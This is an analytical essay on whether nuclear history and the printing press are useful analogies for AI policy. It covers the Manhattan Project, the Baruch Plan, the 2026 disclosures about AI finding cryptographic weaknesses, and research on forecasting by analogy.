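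Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission. Szilárd persuaded Fermi's group at Columbia University to withhold its finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists had measured less pure graphite, so they ruled graphite out and waited for heavy water from a single plant in Norway. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

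Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts in 2015 for their bearing on AI and judged that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz, Grace also thought the campaign probably helped to create later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others would use their work.

### The race with Germany

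By 1939 Szilárd's fear of a German bomb outweighed his distrust of governments. He helped draft the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such weapons might be possible. Michael Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) that this letter precipitated the Manhattan Project, but Einstein asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, money for experiments and a supply of uranium ore. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. He approved a serious programme only on 9 October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that an aeroplane could carry a uranium bomb.

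The US Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. More than four-fifths of the money went on plants for making bomb material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. It is chemically identical to the rest, so the project built enormous plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate it by its tiny difference in weight. At Hanford, in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also explode. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. At its peak the project employed more than 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

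In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina put the project's cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Belfield writes that spending in the peak year reached 0.4% of US economic output.

The Americans were racing almost alone to build an atomic bomb. According to Belfield, Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and because arms production needed the materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that an explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. The Allies learned most of this only in late 1944, when investigators found the papers of German physicists at Strasbourg. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos that winter because there was no German bomb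 to deter, the only scientist to do so. Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst whose memoir Belfield draws on, writes that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why he was leaving.

### The warnings of 1945

Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued at full speed. In June a committee at the University of Chicago led by the physicist James Franck argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted an arms race, greater international tension and a loss of American moral authority. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from other countries. The government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

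In July Szilárd collected seventy signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The signatories warned that otherwise the world's cities "will be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Belfield says that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, prevented the petition from reaching Truman. The surviving paperwork suggests that Groves was responsible. He kept the petition until 1 August before passing it to the War Department. Truman almost certainly never read it.

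The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July. Oppenheimer had named the test Trinity. The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of deaths from the bombings by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the hydrogen bomb

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before it was ready, and they rejected the idea. In March 1946 a committee chaired by the diplomat Dean Acheson, with a panel under David Lilienthal, published a detailed scheme for international control. The committee argued that inspection alone would fail, because the same mines, plants and reactors can be used for both power and bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority own everything dangerous and license countries to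 carry out only safe activities. Any enrichment plant a government built for itself would then be proof of cheating, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added tougher terms in June 1946. The Security Council would punish violators, and no great power could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested the first of two more bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten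 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet agreement.

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That autumn Oppenheimer, Fermi and other advisers opposed developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them in January 1950, and Belfield notes that several of the advisers kept working on the weapon. American scientists tested its principle in May 1951. That December, a reactor in Idaho produced the first usable nuclear electricity, enough to light four bulbs.

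### A call to build

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all domains. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the idea as a centralised, state-led effort that would coordinate private companies. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, made a similar call in July 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for such a programme on security grounds, claiming that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

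The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 uses the same comparison for a different purpose. The commission wanted the country to race towards a new kind of AI, whereas Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* describes the Genesis Mission as using AI for simulations, data analysis and experiments. The mission's closest link to the Manhattan Project is that it belongs to the Department of Energy, which inherited the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

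In a CSIS article, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen are more specific than most people who call for a second Manhattan Project. They point out that the army provided roads, power, water, guards and counterintelligence, which let the scientists get on with their work, and they want the army to do the same for data centres. They also concede that an AI project would not depend on a single breakthrough or laboratory. That is sensible, but it gives up much of what made the original unusual, and what remains resembles ordinary support for an industry.

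Martin and Halina object that comparisons with the Manhattan Project borrow the prestige of a famous success. Their objection is strong because people don't name proposals after crash programmes that disappointed. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, a crash programme for AI launched in 1982, ended a decade later far short of its goals.

### A warning about races

Belfield uses the same history to argue against a sprint. The scientists' advocacy and labour made the Manhattan Project possible, and they offered both because they mistakenly believed they were racing Germany. He therefore thinks the main effect of their work was to bring nuclear weapons into the world early, perhaps by a decade.

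His other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American officials and analysts believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, was so sure of war that he did not join the pension scheme. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. The government classified the estimate above top secret, which kept most people from learning that they had been wrong.

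Belfield fears that people worried about AI will one day support an American sprint to AGI because they believe China is ahead. He advises them to check that a race exists, be wary when officials insist on secrecy, and remember that a sprint needs their help.

Commenters on Belfield's essay raised good objections. They pointed out that scientists in 1939 could not know what Germany would do, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. One noted that Belfield's lessons ignore the opposite mistake in his own examples, when American officials expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield agreed that two cases cannot show which mistake is more common and said he meant them as cautionary tales. He also conceded that joining the project in 1939–1942 was defensible. His argument is strongest for late 1944, when better information had arrived but changed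 almost nothing.

Belfield's check is easier to make for China now than it was for Germany during the war. Nobody in wartime Chicago could examine a German reactor, but anyone can now download Chinese models and test them. There is certainly commercial competition, but published models do not show whether a government is also running a secret crash programme. To detect one, Belfield suggests tracking computing power, state spending and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

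Other writers draw lessons about the scientists. Posner describes people who knew that science was moving faster than society's ability to set limits, and who felt powerless to impose any. Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons for building it and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. He concludes that if a superintelligent AI is possible, people will very probably build it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues, like Belfield, that scientists have considerable influence and so are responsible for what they make. The dates help reconcile these views, since physicists had great influence between 1939 and 1941, when officials depended on them to say whether a bomb was possible, but very little by the summer of 1945.

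### A model for control

In a 2021 study, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe look for lessons in the failure of the Baruch Plan. As Hatz summarises it, support for international control eroded because of growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Secrecy damaged deliberation within governments as well as trust between them. Zaidi and Dafoe still find hope in the years from 1944 to 1951, when serious people discussed handing the most powerful weapon in the world to an international body, an idea that would have sounded naive a few years earlier.

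Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in Hatz's review, explain the Baruch Plan's failure more simply. They argue that the Soviets saw it as a plan to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. Boudreaux's group doubts that governments will agree on AI until they have a similar shared interest. On this reading, an American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead would look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to Gromyko.

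The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) uses the history to criticise a proposal to do most AI safety work just before developers reach powerful AI and to rely on secrecy to keep rivals back until then. He points out that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, included an assurance that no substantial amount of information had got out. If key ideas leak at a similar rate today, rivals will follow closely and the leader will have little time left for safety.

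Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) draw their analogy from the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They propose a counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state could sabotage a rival's data centres and so deter it from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence discourages the use of existing weapons, and a launch is obvious. This scheme would instead discourage development, which is harder to observe. A government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's training run was getting close to superintelligence, and be confident enough in that judgment to attack. A false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

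### Hatz's review of 43 studies

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included studies that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and sorted the resulting 43 by the problem each addresses.

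| Problem area | Nuclear history used | A typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of the technology | Fission research, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | A shock can briefly make ambitious proposals possible |
| International security | Arms races, deterrence, non-proliferation | Control advanced chips as states control bomb material |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arms-control treaties | Combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one |
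| Safety regulation within a country | Nuclear power regulators, liability law | Make developers show beforehand that risks are below a set limit |

Many of the 43 studies consider an "IAEA for AI", and most of those that analyse it stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even though the nuclear material it inspects is physical. AI software is harder to monitor and changes faster, private companies develop most of it, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The studies of domestic regulation are more optimistic.

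The review's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the cases differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe exactly how AI competition is different. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful caution. The analogy also makes bold options easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international ownership of nuclear plants.

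This is a fair answer to critics who think that listing differences settles the matter, but the review's method favours that answer. Hatz left out work that discussed the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case, so most of the writers in the sample had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying. The review also describes how researchers use the analogy without testing whether their advice was good. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), for example, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

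Hatz observes that early studies comparing AI with nuclear history mostly looked at the 1940s, while later ones mostly looked at inspection and treaties, perhaps because AI had advanced. Which nuclear precedent is most useful may change faster than researchers can write about it.

### Martin and Halina's comparison, seven years on

Martin and Halina wrote in 2019, before most people had heard of large language models. Some of their five differences have shrunk since then.

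They first argue that the Manhattan Project drew on about half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. They overstate how settled the physics was. Scientists discovered plutonium only in the winter of 1940–41, and in 1944 they had to abandon one bomb design because reactor-made plutonium behaved unexpectedly. There is still no theory of intelligence, but developers have found a method that works without one. Kwon and Jensen say that AI now relies on known mathematics and model designs, and that progress comes from refinement, chips and scale. A large investment in AI is therefore much less risky than it was in 2019.

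The Manhattan Project also differs from AI development in having had a clear goal. Everybody at the Trinity test could see that the bomb worked, but people do not agree on what would count as AGI. Deadlines and treaties that depend on the arrival of AGI have the same problem. Narrower goals can be as clear as the bomb's, such as solving a mathematical problem, where a correct proof leaves little room for argument. In *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Cade Metz reports that an unreleased OpenAI system solved a problem that carried a million-dollar prize in September 2026.

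The Manhattan Project also put a very large number of experts under military direction. Martin and Halina thought that no modern government could repeat this for AI, and none has. The leading researchers work for rival companies and can resign. But Washington's influence has grown a lot. In 2025, the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Sarah Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) that the president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking agency, used Anthropic's most powerful model anyway, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

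Martin and Halina doubted that anyone would spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project in peacetime, and predicted that the whole world would take decades to spend a comparable sum. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have since reported well over $300 billion of combined capital spending for 2025 alone, much of it on data centres. That is around ten times the project's full cost at 2019 prices, and more than 1% of American output, compared with 0.4% in the project's peak year. But the money is spread across several competing firms and many uses, so it still lacks the concentration that Martin and Halina described.

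Finally, they argue that fear of Hitler gave the project an urgency that AI lacked. Fear about AI has since grown and become more complicated. Tallarita notes that many people at leading AI companies think superintelligence might destroy civilisation. In 1942 the physicists mostly feared somebody else's bomb, while AI developers say they fear both a rival's system and their own. Fear of a rival's system encourages them to hurry, while fear of their own encourages them to slow down.

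Martin and Halina accept only one likeness, that technical specialists have little say over how others use what they make, and it has held up well. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out partly over the bulk collection of data on American citizens. OpenAI agreed that the military could use its AI for all lawful purposes, though it says this excludes mass surveillance and direct control of autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder. Unlike Franck's committee, a company can refuse a customer. But the government had other suppliers, and Anthropic's refusal did not keep its model out of the NSA.

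Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison. It grew piecemeal under private ownership, amid arguments about who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work at scale. The spread of chatbots and office software fits this pattern well. The comparison is less useful for a model that can find weaknesses in other people's computer systems, because early electrical engineers had nothing comparable to keep from an enemy.

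### Weapons, products and copies

Which differences matter most depends on how the analogy is used. For people who want international control of AI, a serious obstacle is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. In 1946 almost nobody had a use for uranium except in bombs and research, so the proposed international authority would have required most countries to give up something they did not yet have. A similar authority for AI would take over part of the ordinary economy that millions of businesses already depend on. The obstacle is smaller for particular abilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking codes, because a developer could withhold those and still sell a useful product.

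The US government has less control over AI than it had over the Manhattan Project, but the difference is one of degree. AI companies own the models and decide when to train them. But The Information reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first because the government asked it to. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Roosevelt could direct his scientists' work and keep its results, whereas the present government mostly intervenes when a company is ready to release a model.

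AI also has no obvious equivalent of the Trinity test, which marked the point at which the bomb existed and gave Bohr and Franck a deadline. Each new AI model is usually somewhat better than the last. With no single day of victory, the case for a crash programme is weaker, and it is harder to know when to make an agreement. Small improvements can still add up to a dangerous ability before anyone has agreed that it matters.

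Makrehchi concedes the most important difference for controlling the technology itself, which is that bombs need scarce material while a model's weights are easy to copy, so anyone who steals the file has the whole product. Several researchers in Hatz's review therefore look to chips as the counterpart of uranium. Advanced chips are physical, a few companies make them, and training a leading model takes enormous numbers. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed this argument in 2024, acknowledge that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Controls on chips can slow the making of a powerful model, but once the weights are out, running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

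### AI and secret cryptography in December 2026

Encryption keeps messages, bank accounts and state secrets private by relying on mathematical problems that would take computers far too long to solve. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer of 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on that mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

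The secret was kept for months, then came out over about ten days. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly withholding important discoveries, and rumours spread that one of them had cracked a widely used encryption system called RSA-2048. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a scrambled version of an unpublished paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how somebody used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Anthropic published its papers the next evening.

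They concerned some of the newer "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist future quantum computers. The main result was theoretical. According to Anthropic, whose account Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the new method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anybody uses. Aaronson could not see why the company had waited once the rumours started, since there was no immediate danger. People abused him online for answering questions about what he had heard, and at least one demanded that his university dismiss him.

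Other findings remained secret. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, without saying which existing methods were at risk. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the details but did not announce a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their explanation that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

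Few people writing about the dispute compare it with the bomb. VandeHei and the companies do not, and Aaronson's post never mentions nuclear weapons, although it shares its title with Groves's 1962 memoir of the Manhattan Project. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* uses the analogy of an asteroid instead. Astronomers publicly revised their estimates of its chance of hitting the Earth as they learned more.

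The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* draws the parallel, noting that Soviet spies had details of the bomb before the Americans had tested it, but that the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one. In mathematics, by contrast, it argues that knowing and doing are almost the same. It offers some reassurance that companies can protect these discoveries by locking up the models, since no human could make them unaided. This seems too optimistic. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that the next developer with a strong enough model could find them too. In 1939, physicists in Paris likewise reached their result on neutrons without a leak.

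In 1939 and 1940, Szilárd wanted physicists to keep their fission research secret, and governments took little notice. In 2026, by contrast, a government asked for a pause and the scientists' employers argued for carrying on. The companies have a justification that nobody working on the bomb had. Cryptography becomes safer when friendly researchers look for flaws first, because people can replace an encryption method before anyone breaks it, whereas no city could be protected from an atomic bomb.

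To get them to do so, the government had to admit publicly that something was wrong, and other laboratories can infer from that admission where to look, much as Flyorov did from the missing fission papers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. How long the details need to stay secret depends on how quickly everyone else switches.

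## How well historical analogies have predicted and guided

Nobody will know for years whether most AI forecasts based on the printing press or the atomic bomb are right. A similar forecast from 1998 is easier to judge, in which James Dewar, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, used the printing press to predict the effects of the internet.

### Dewar's forecast for the internet

Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, argued that the press was the first medium that let a few people reach a great many quickly, and that networked computers were the first that let many people reach many others. He thought no invention between the two had changed communication as much. Since the press had helped bring about the Reformation, the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution, he expected the internet to have effects on a similar scale.

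He supported this with parallels in how people store, search, own and acquire knowledge. Printers competed to offer better indexes, for example, and computers let readers search a whole text for any word. Readers of printed books wrote in about mistakes and waited for the next edition, while an online discussion group could correct its list of frequently asked questions at once. Dewar drew four conclusions:

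1. The internet would change society as dramatically as printing changed Europe between 1450 and 1650.
2. Its unintended consequences would matter more than the intended ones.
3. The full effects would take decades to appear.
4. Governments should leave the internet unregulated and try out policies in small experiments.

He called this "speculation of the highest order" and explained that he had spent only four weeks on it.

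The argument depended on the internet lasting, so Dewar also described what it would look like in 2010, using figures he called very conservative. The table compares them with the official figures from *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (File 2013), a Census Bureau report.

| Share of US households | Dewar's figure for his own time | Official, 1997 | Official, 2000 | Dewar's figure for 2010 | Official, 2010 |
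|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a computer | 28% | 36.6% | 51.0% | about 50% | 76.7% |
| Online at home | 11% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 30% | 71.1% |

American households passed both of Dewar's forecasts for 2010 by 2000, and his starting figures were already out of date when he published them. But he was right that rich, well-educated, white and Asian households would remain more likely to be connected. In 2010, 93% of households with incomes above $100,000 had broadband, compared with 43% of those below $25,000, according to *New Commerce Department Report Shows Broadband Adoption Rises but Digital Divide Persists* (2011), a release from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

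Dewar's low figures are little help in judging the analogy, because nothing in Gutenberg's Europe bears on how many Americans would buy a modem. He guessed low on purpose, since he only had to show that the internet would not fade away as citizens' band radio had. He also noted that the growth rates of the time, if they continued, would connect the whole world before 2010. He was right to distrust that projection, as only about three in ten people were online in 2010.

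His first conclusion is still hard to judge. The internet has changed shopping, news, work and politics in most countries, but nobody has a way to measure those changes against the division of western Christendom. Dewar's colleague Carl Builder had made a more definite forecast from the same analogy, that information technology could reduce the power of nation-states as the press had helped to reduce the power of the Church. So far that looks wrong. Governments still tax, police and wage war much as they did in 1998, and several of them use the internet to watch their own citizens.

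The forecast about unintended consequences has held up well. Dewar could already point to ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, which its builders meant for sharing computing power and its users turned into a mail system. In 2004 a Harvard student started Facebook as a college directory, and within about a dozen years governments were worrying about its influence on elections. Companies have since trained language models on text that people put online for other reasons. But Dewar himself wrote that every successful technology has unintended consequences, so this forecast hardly depended on the printing press analogy. He also inferred that technologists, who forecast by looking at what a technology can do, would probably be inaccurate. But Nicholas Negroponte, one of the technologists he named, predicted in 1995 that people would read a daily newspaper put together for them alone, which fairly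 describes a social media feed.

It was reasonable to expect the full effects to take decades, and researchers still argue about what social media does to teenagers. But some of the losers were obvious much sooner. American newspapers' advertising revenue roughly halved between 2005 and 2012. Dewar was also wrong on one of his few specific claims. He wrote that copyright "will not work on networked computers", but American courts shut down the file-sharing service Napster in 2001, and legal streaming later restored the music industry's income.

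Dewar based his advice on regulation mostly on the printing press analogy, and this is the weakest part of his paper. He argued that the countries that regulated printing least gained the most. His examples were the Dutch printers who kept publishing science while Catholic censors pursued the followers of Copernicus, and the Islamic empires that held back the press until the nineteenth century. But England licensed books for most of the seventeenth century, and Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687 with its licence printed on the title page. The internet's history is just as mixed. The United States regulated it lightly and American companies came to dominate it, as Dewar would have expected, but China's economy grew from about $1 trillion in 1998 to more than $18 trillion in 2024 while the government censored the internet heavily.

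Dewar also said little about harms. He listed viruses, harassment and chain letters among the internet's early abuses, but admitted that historians had barely explored the harm done by the printing press. Without an account of those harms, the argument that an unregulated technology's benefits outweigh them is incomplete.

In *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet* (2007), Dewar and Ang still recommended the printing press as a guide to internet policy, although other observers preferred to compare the internet with radio, the telephone, television or the video recorder. Someone who started from radio could easily have reached the opposite advice, since governments license broadcasters.

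### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

One forecast cannot show whether reasoning from past cases usually works. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, tested the method on eight real conflicts whose outcomes they knew, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over water. They disguised the conflicts so that participants would not recognise them.

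The method they proposed, structured analogies, is meant to stop people from seizing on the first comparison that comes to mind. Each expert reads a description of the conflict, lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then turns the answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

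Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared these forecasts with those of experts who used their own judgement. Green had earlier tested more methods on the same conflicts in a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisons in Conflicts* (2003). The figures for guesswork and for students come from *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

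| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 29% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Game theorists | about 33% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Students acting out the conflict in assigned roles | 62% |

Structured analogies did better than guessing but were still wrong more often than right. The samples were also small. In the thesis, 41 experts made 60 forecasts with analogies and 96 without. If we treat those forecasts as independent, the true advantage of analogies over unaided judgement could range from slightly below zero to about 29 percentage points.

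The 60% figure is the most useful one for thinking about AI because it comes from experts who had at least two analogies and had lived through the closest one. Many people who compare AI with the printing press have only that analogy, and nobody alive remembers life before printing. Many people do remember the arrival of the internet, which is a reason to give it more attention as an analogy than it usually gets.

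Later research has mostly agreed that analogies help. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave 55 people with some relevant knowledge a disguised description of a European space mission and asked them to predict whether it would meet its objectives. Those who used analogies were more accurate than those who relied on their own judgement, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. But everyone was forecasting the same mission, so the result may not apply to other projects. The paper also cites a review in which Armstrong and Green assessed a method they had invented, structured analogies, and found that it cut errors by 40% on average across ten comparisons.

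### The same method applied to climate change

Green and Armstrong later used structured analogies to forecast the outcome of the alarm over global warming. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, they collected 71 proposed analogies and kept the 26 that involved forecasts of human-caused catastrophe, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. They concluded that none of the 26 alarms had been accurate, which implied that the global warming alarm would not be either.

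The statistician Andrew Gelman thought that Green and Armstrong had miscoded two cases he knew something about (Gelman 2013, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*). The first, which he had researched himself, was the warning that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong coded this forecast as the opposite of the truth, as if radon saved lives, although most experts believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The second was the fear that power lines cause cancer. Gelman accepted that this was a false alarm but thought it should have been coded as no effect instead of a beneficial one. He also doubted that either danger resembled global warming, since both were clearly limited in size.

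Readers of Gelman's post noticed that the list contained no alarm that had proved accurate, and one of them recalled that Armstrong had earlier challenged Al Gore to a bet on the climate. A fixed rule for turning cases into a forecast does not protect against bias if the forecaster chooses and codes the cases. The experiments on conflicts avoided this problem because the researchers did not pick the analogies and could check the answers against real outcomes. People who use analogies to forecast the effects of AI do not have that check.

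### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments use analogies under pressure, without anyone scoring the results. The best-known study of this, *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), uses declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to examine how the United States went to war in Vietnam. Khong argues that precedents shaped the decisions as well as justifying them, by helping officials define the problem, judge the stakes, choose a remedy, estimate its chances of success, decide whether it was morally right, and see its dangers. Some historians suspect that leaders decide first and look for a precedent afterwards.

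At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and officials who remembered this believed that giving way in Vietnam would invite further aggression. In Korea, American troops had stopped a communist invasion from the north, which suggested that intervention could succeed. But China had joined the Korean War when those troops came close to its border, which gave officials a reason not to attack North Vietnam too heavily. Khong thinks this explains why President Johnson escalated gradually in 1965 and turned down harsher options.

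The third analogy was Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. George Ball, the under secretary of state, used it to argue that the Americans would fail as well. Ball had also argued that South Vietnam was unlike Korea, because South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, and the United States had fought there under a United Nations mandate. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disputed the comparison with the French in a memorandum to Johnson. Bundy wrote that France had been an unpopular colonial power with a divided public at home, whereas Americans were helping an ally and were broadly united.

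The differences Bundy pointed out were real in 1965, but the American public did not stay united. Each side examined the other's analogy much more critically than its own.

Khong's book gives good reason to think that the choice of precedent affects what officials do. It cannot show how often analogies mislead governments, because it studies one set of decisions that ended badly. Khong also uses psychology research to explain why policymakers often choose precedents poorly, picking cases that look similar on the surface and keeping them despite contrary evidence.

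### Neustadt and May's procedure

Two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, tried to teach future officials to use historical analogies better. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a routine that Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) reduces to five questions: what we know about the situation, what is unclear, what we are presuming, how the situation resembles past events, and how it differs from them. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) presents a version that adds the implications of the similarities and differences, and recommends working through several past cases instead of one.

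Neustadt and May's examples include the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza and set out to vaccinate the whole American population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme when some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary* argues that officials focused too much on 1918 and so neglected crucial differences. One was that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the earlier victims.

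We can try the routine on a claim modelled on Dewar's advice, that the countries regulating AI least will gain the most from it, as happened with printing.

- **Known:** AI has a very wide range of uses, a few companies develop the strongest models, and published models are beyond recall.
- **Unclear:** whether the gains will go to the countries that develop AI or to those that use it well, and how much damage somebody could do with a stolen or misused model.
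- **Presumed:** that rules slow the technology down, and that a country which falls behind stays behind.
- **Likenesses:** nobody can foresee most of the uses, and a strict ruler may drive the business away, as Duke George did in Leipzig.
- **Differences:** the censors of print were trying to suppress ideas, while many proposed rules for AI concern safety tests and the reporting of accidents. A book does nothing until somebody reads it, while an AI agent can carry out a task by itself.

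The history of printing is therefore a reason to be wary of rules on which opinions a model may express. It is little help in judging a rule that developers must test whether a model can break into computer systems, because printers never faced a similar requirement. The history of medicines or aircraft, where regulators require tests before sale, would be a better guide.

The routine took a few minutes and split one claim into two, which is probably the most it can do. It does not show which differences matter. Bundy's memorandum listed the differences well but supported the wrong conclusion.

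### How the choice of cases misleads

People remember the printing press because so much followed it, and the Manhattan Project because the bomb worked. Few people outside computing remember Japan's Fifth Generation project, which fell short of its goals. Drawing analogies only from famous cases therefore makes transformation look more common than it is. If only one new medium in ten transformed society, someone who picked a medium at random would find a transformation one time in ten, but someone who picked the most famous medium would find one every time. The second person would get the same result if the true share were one in a hundred.

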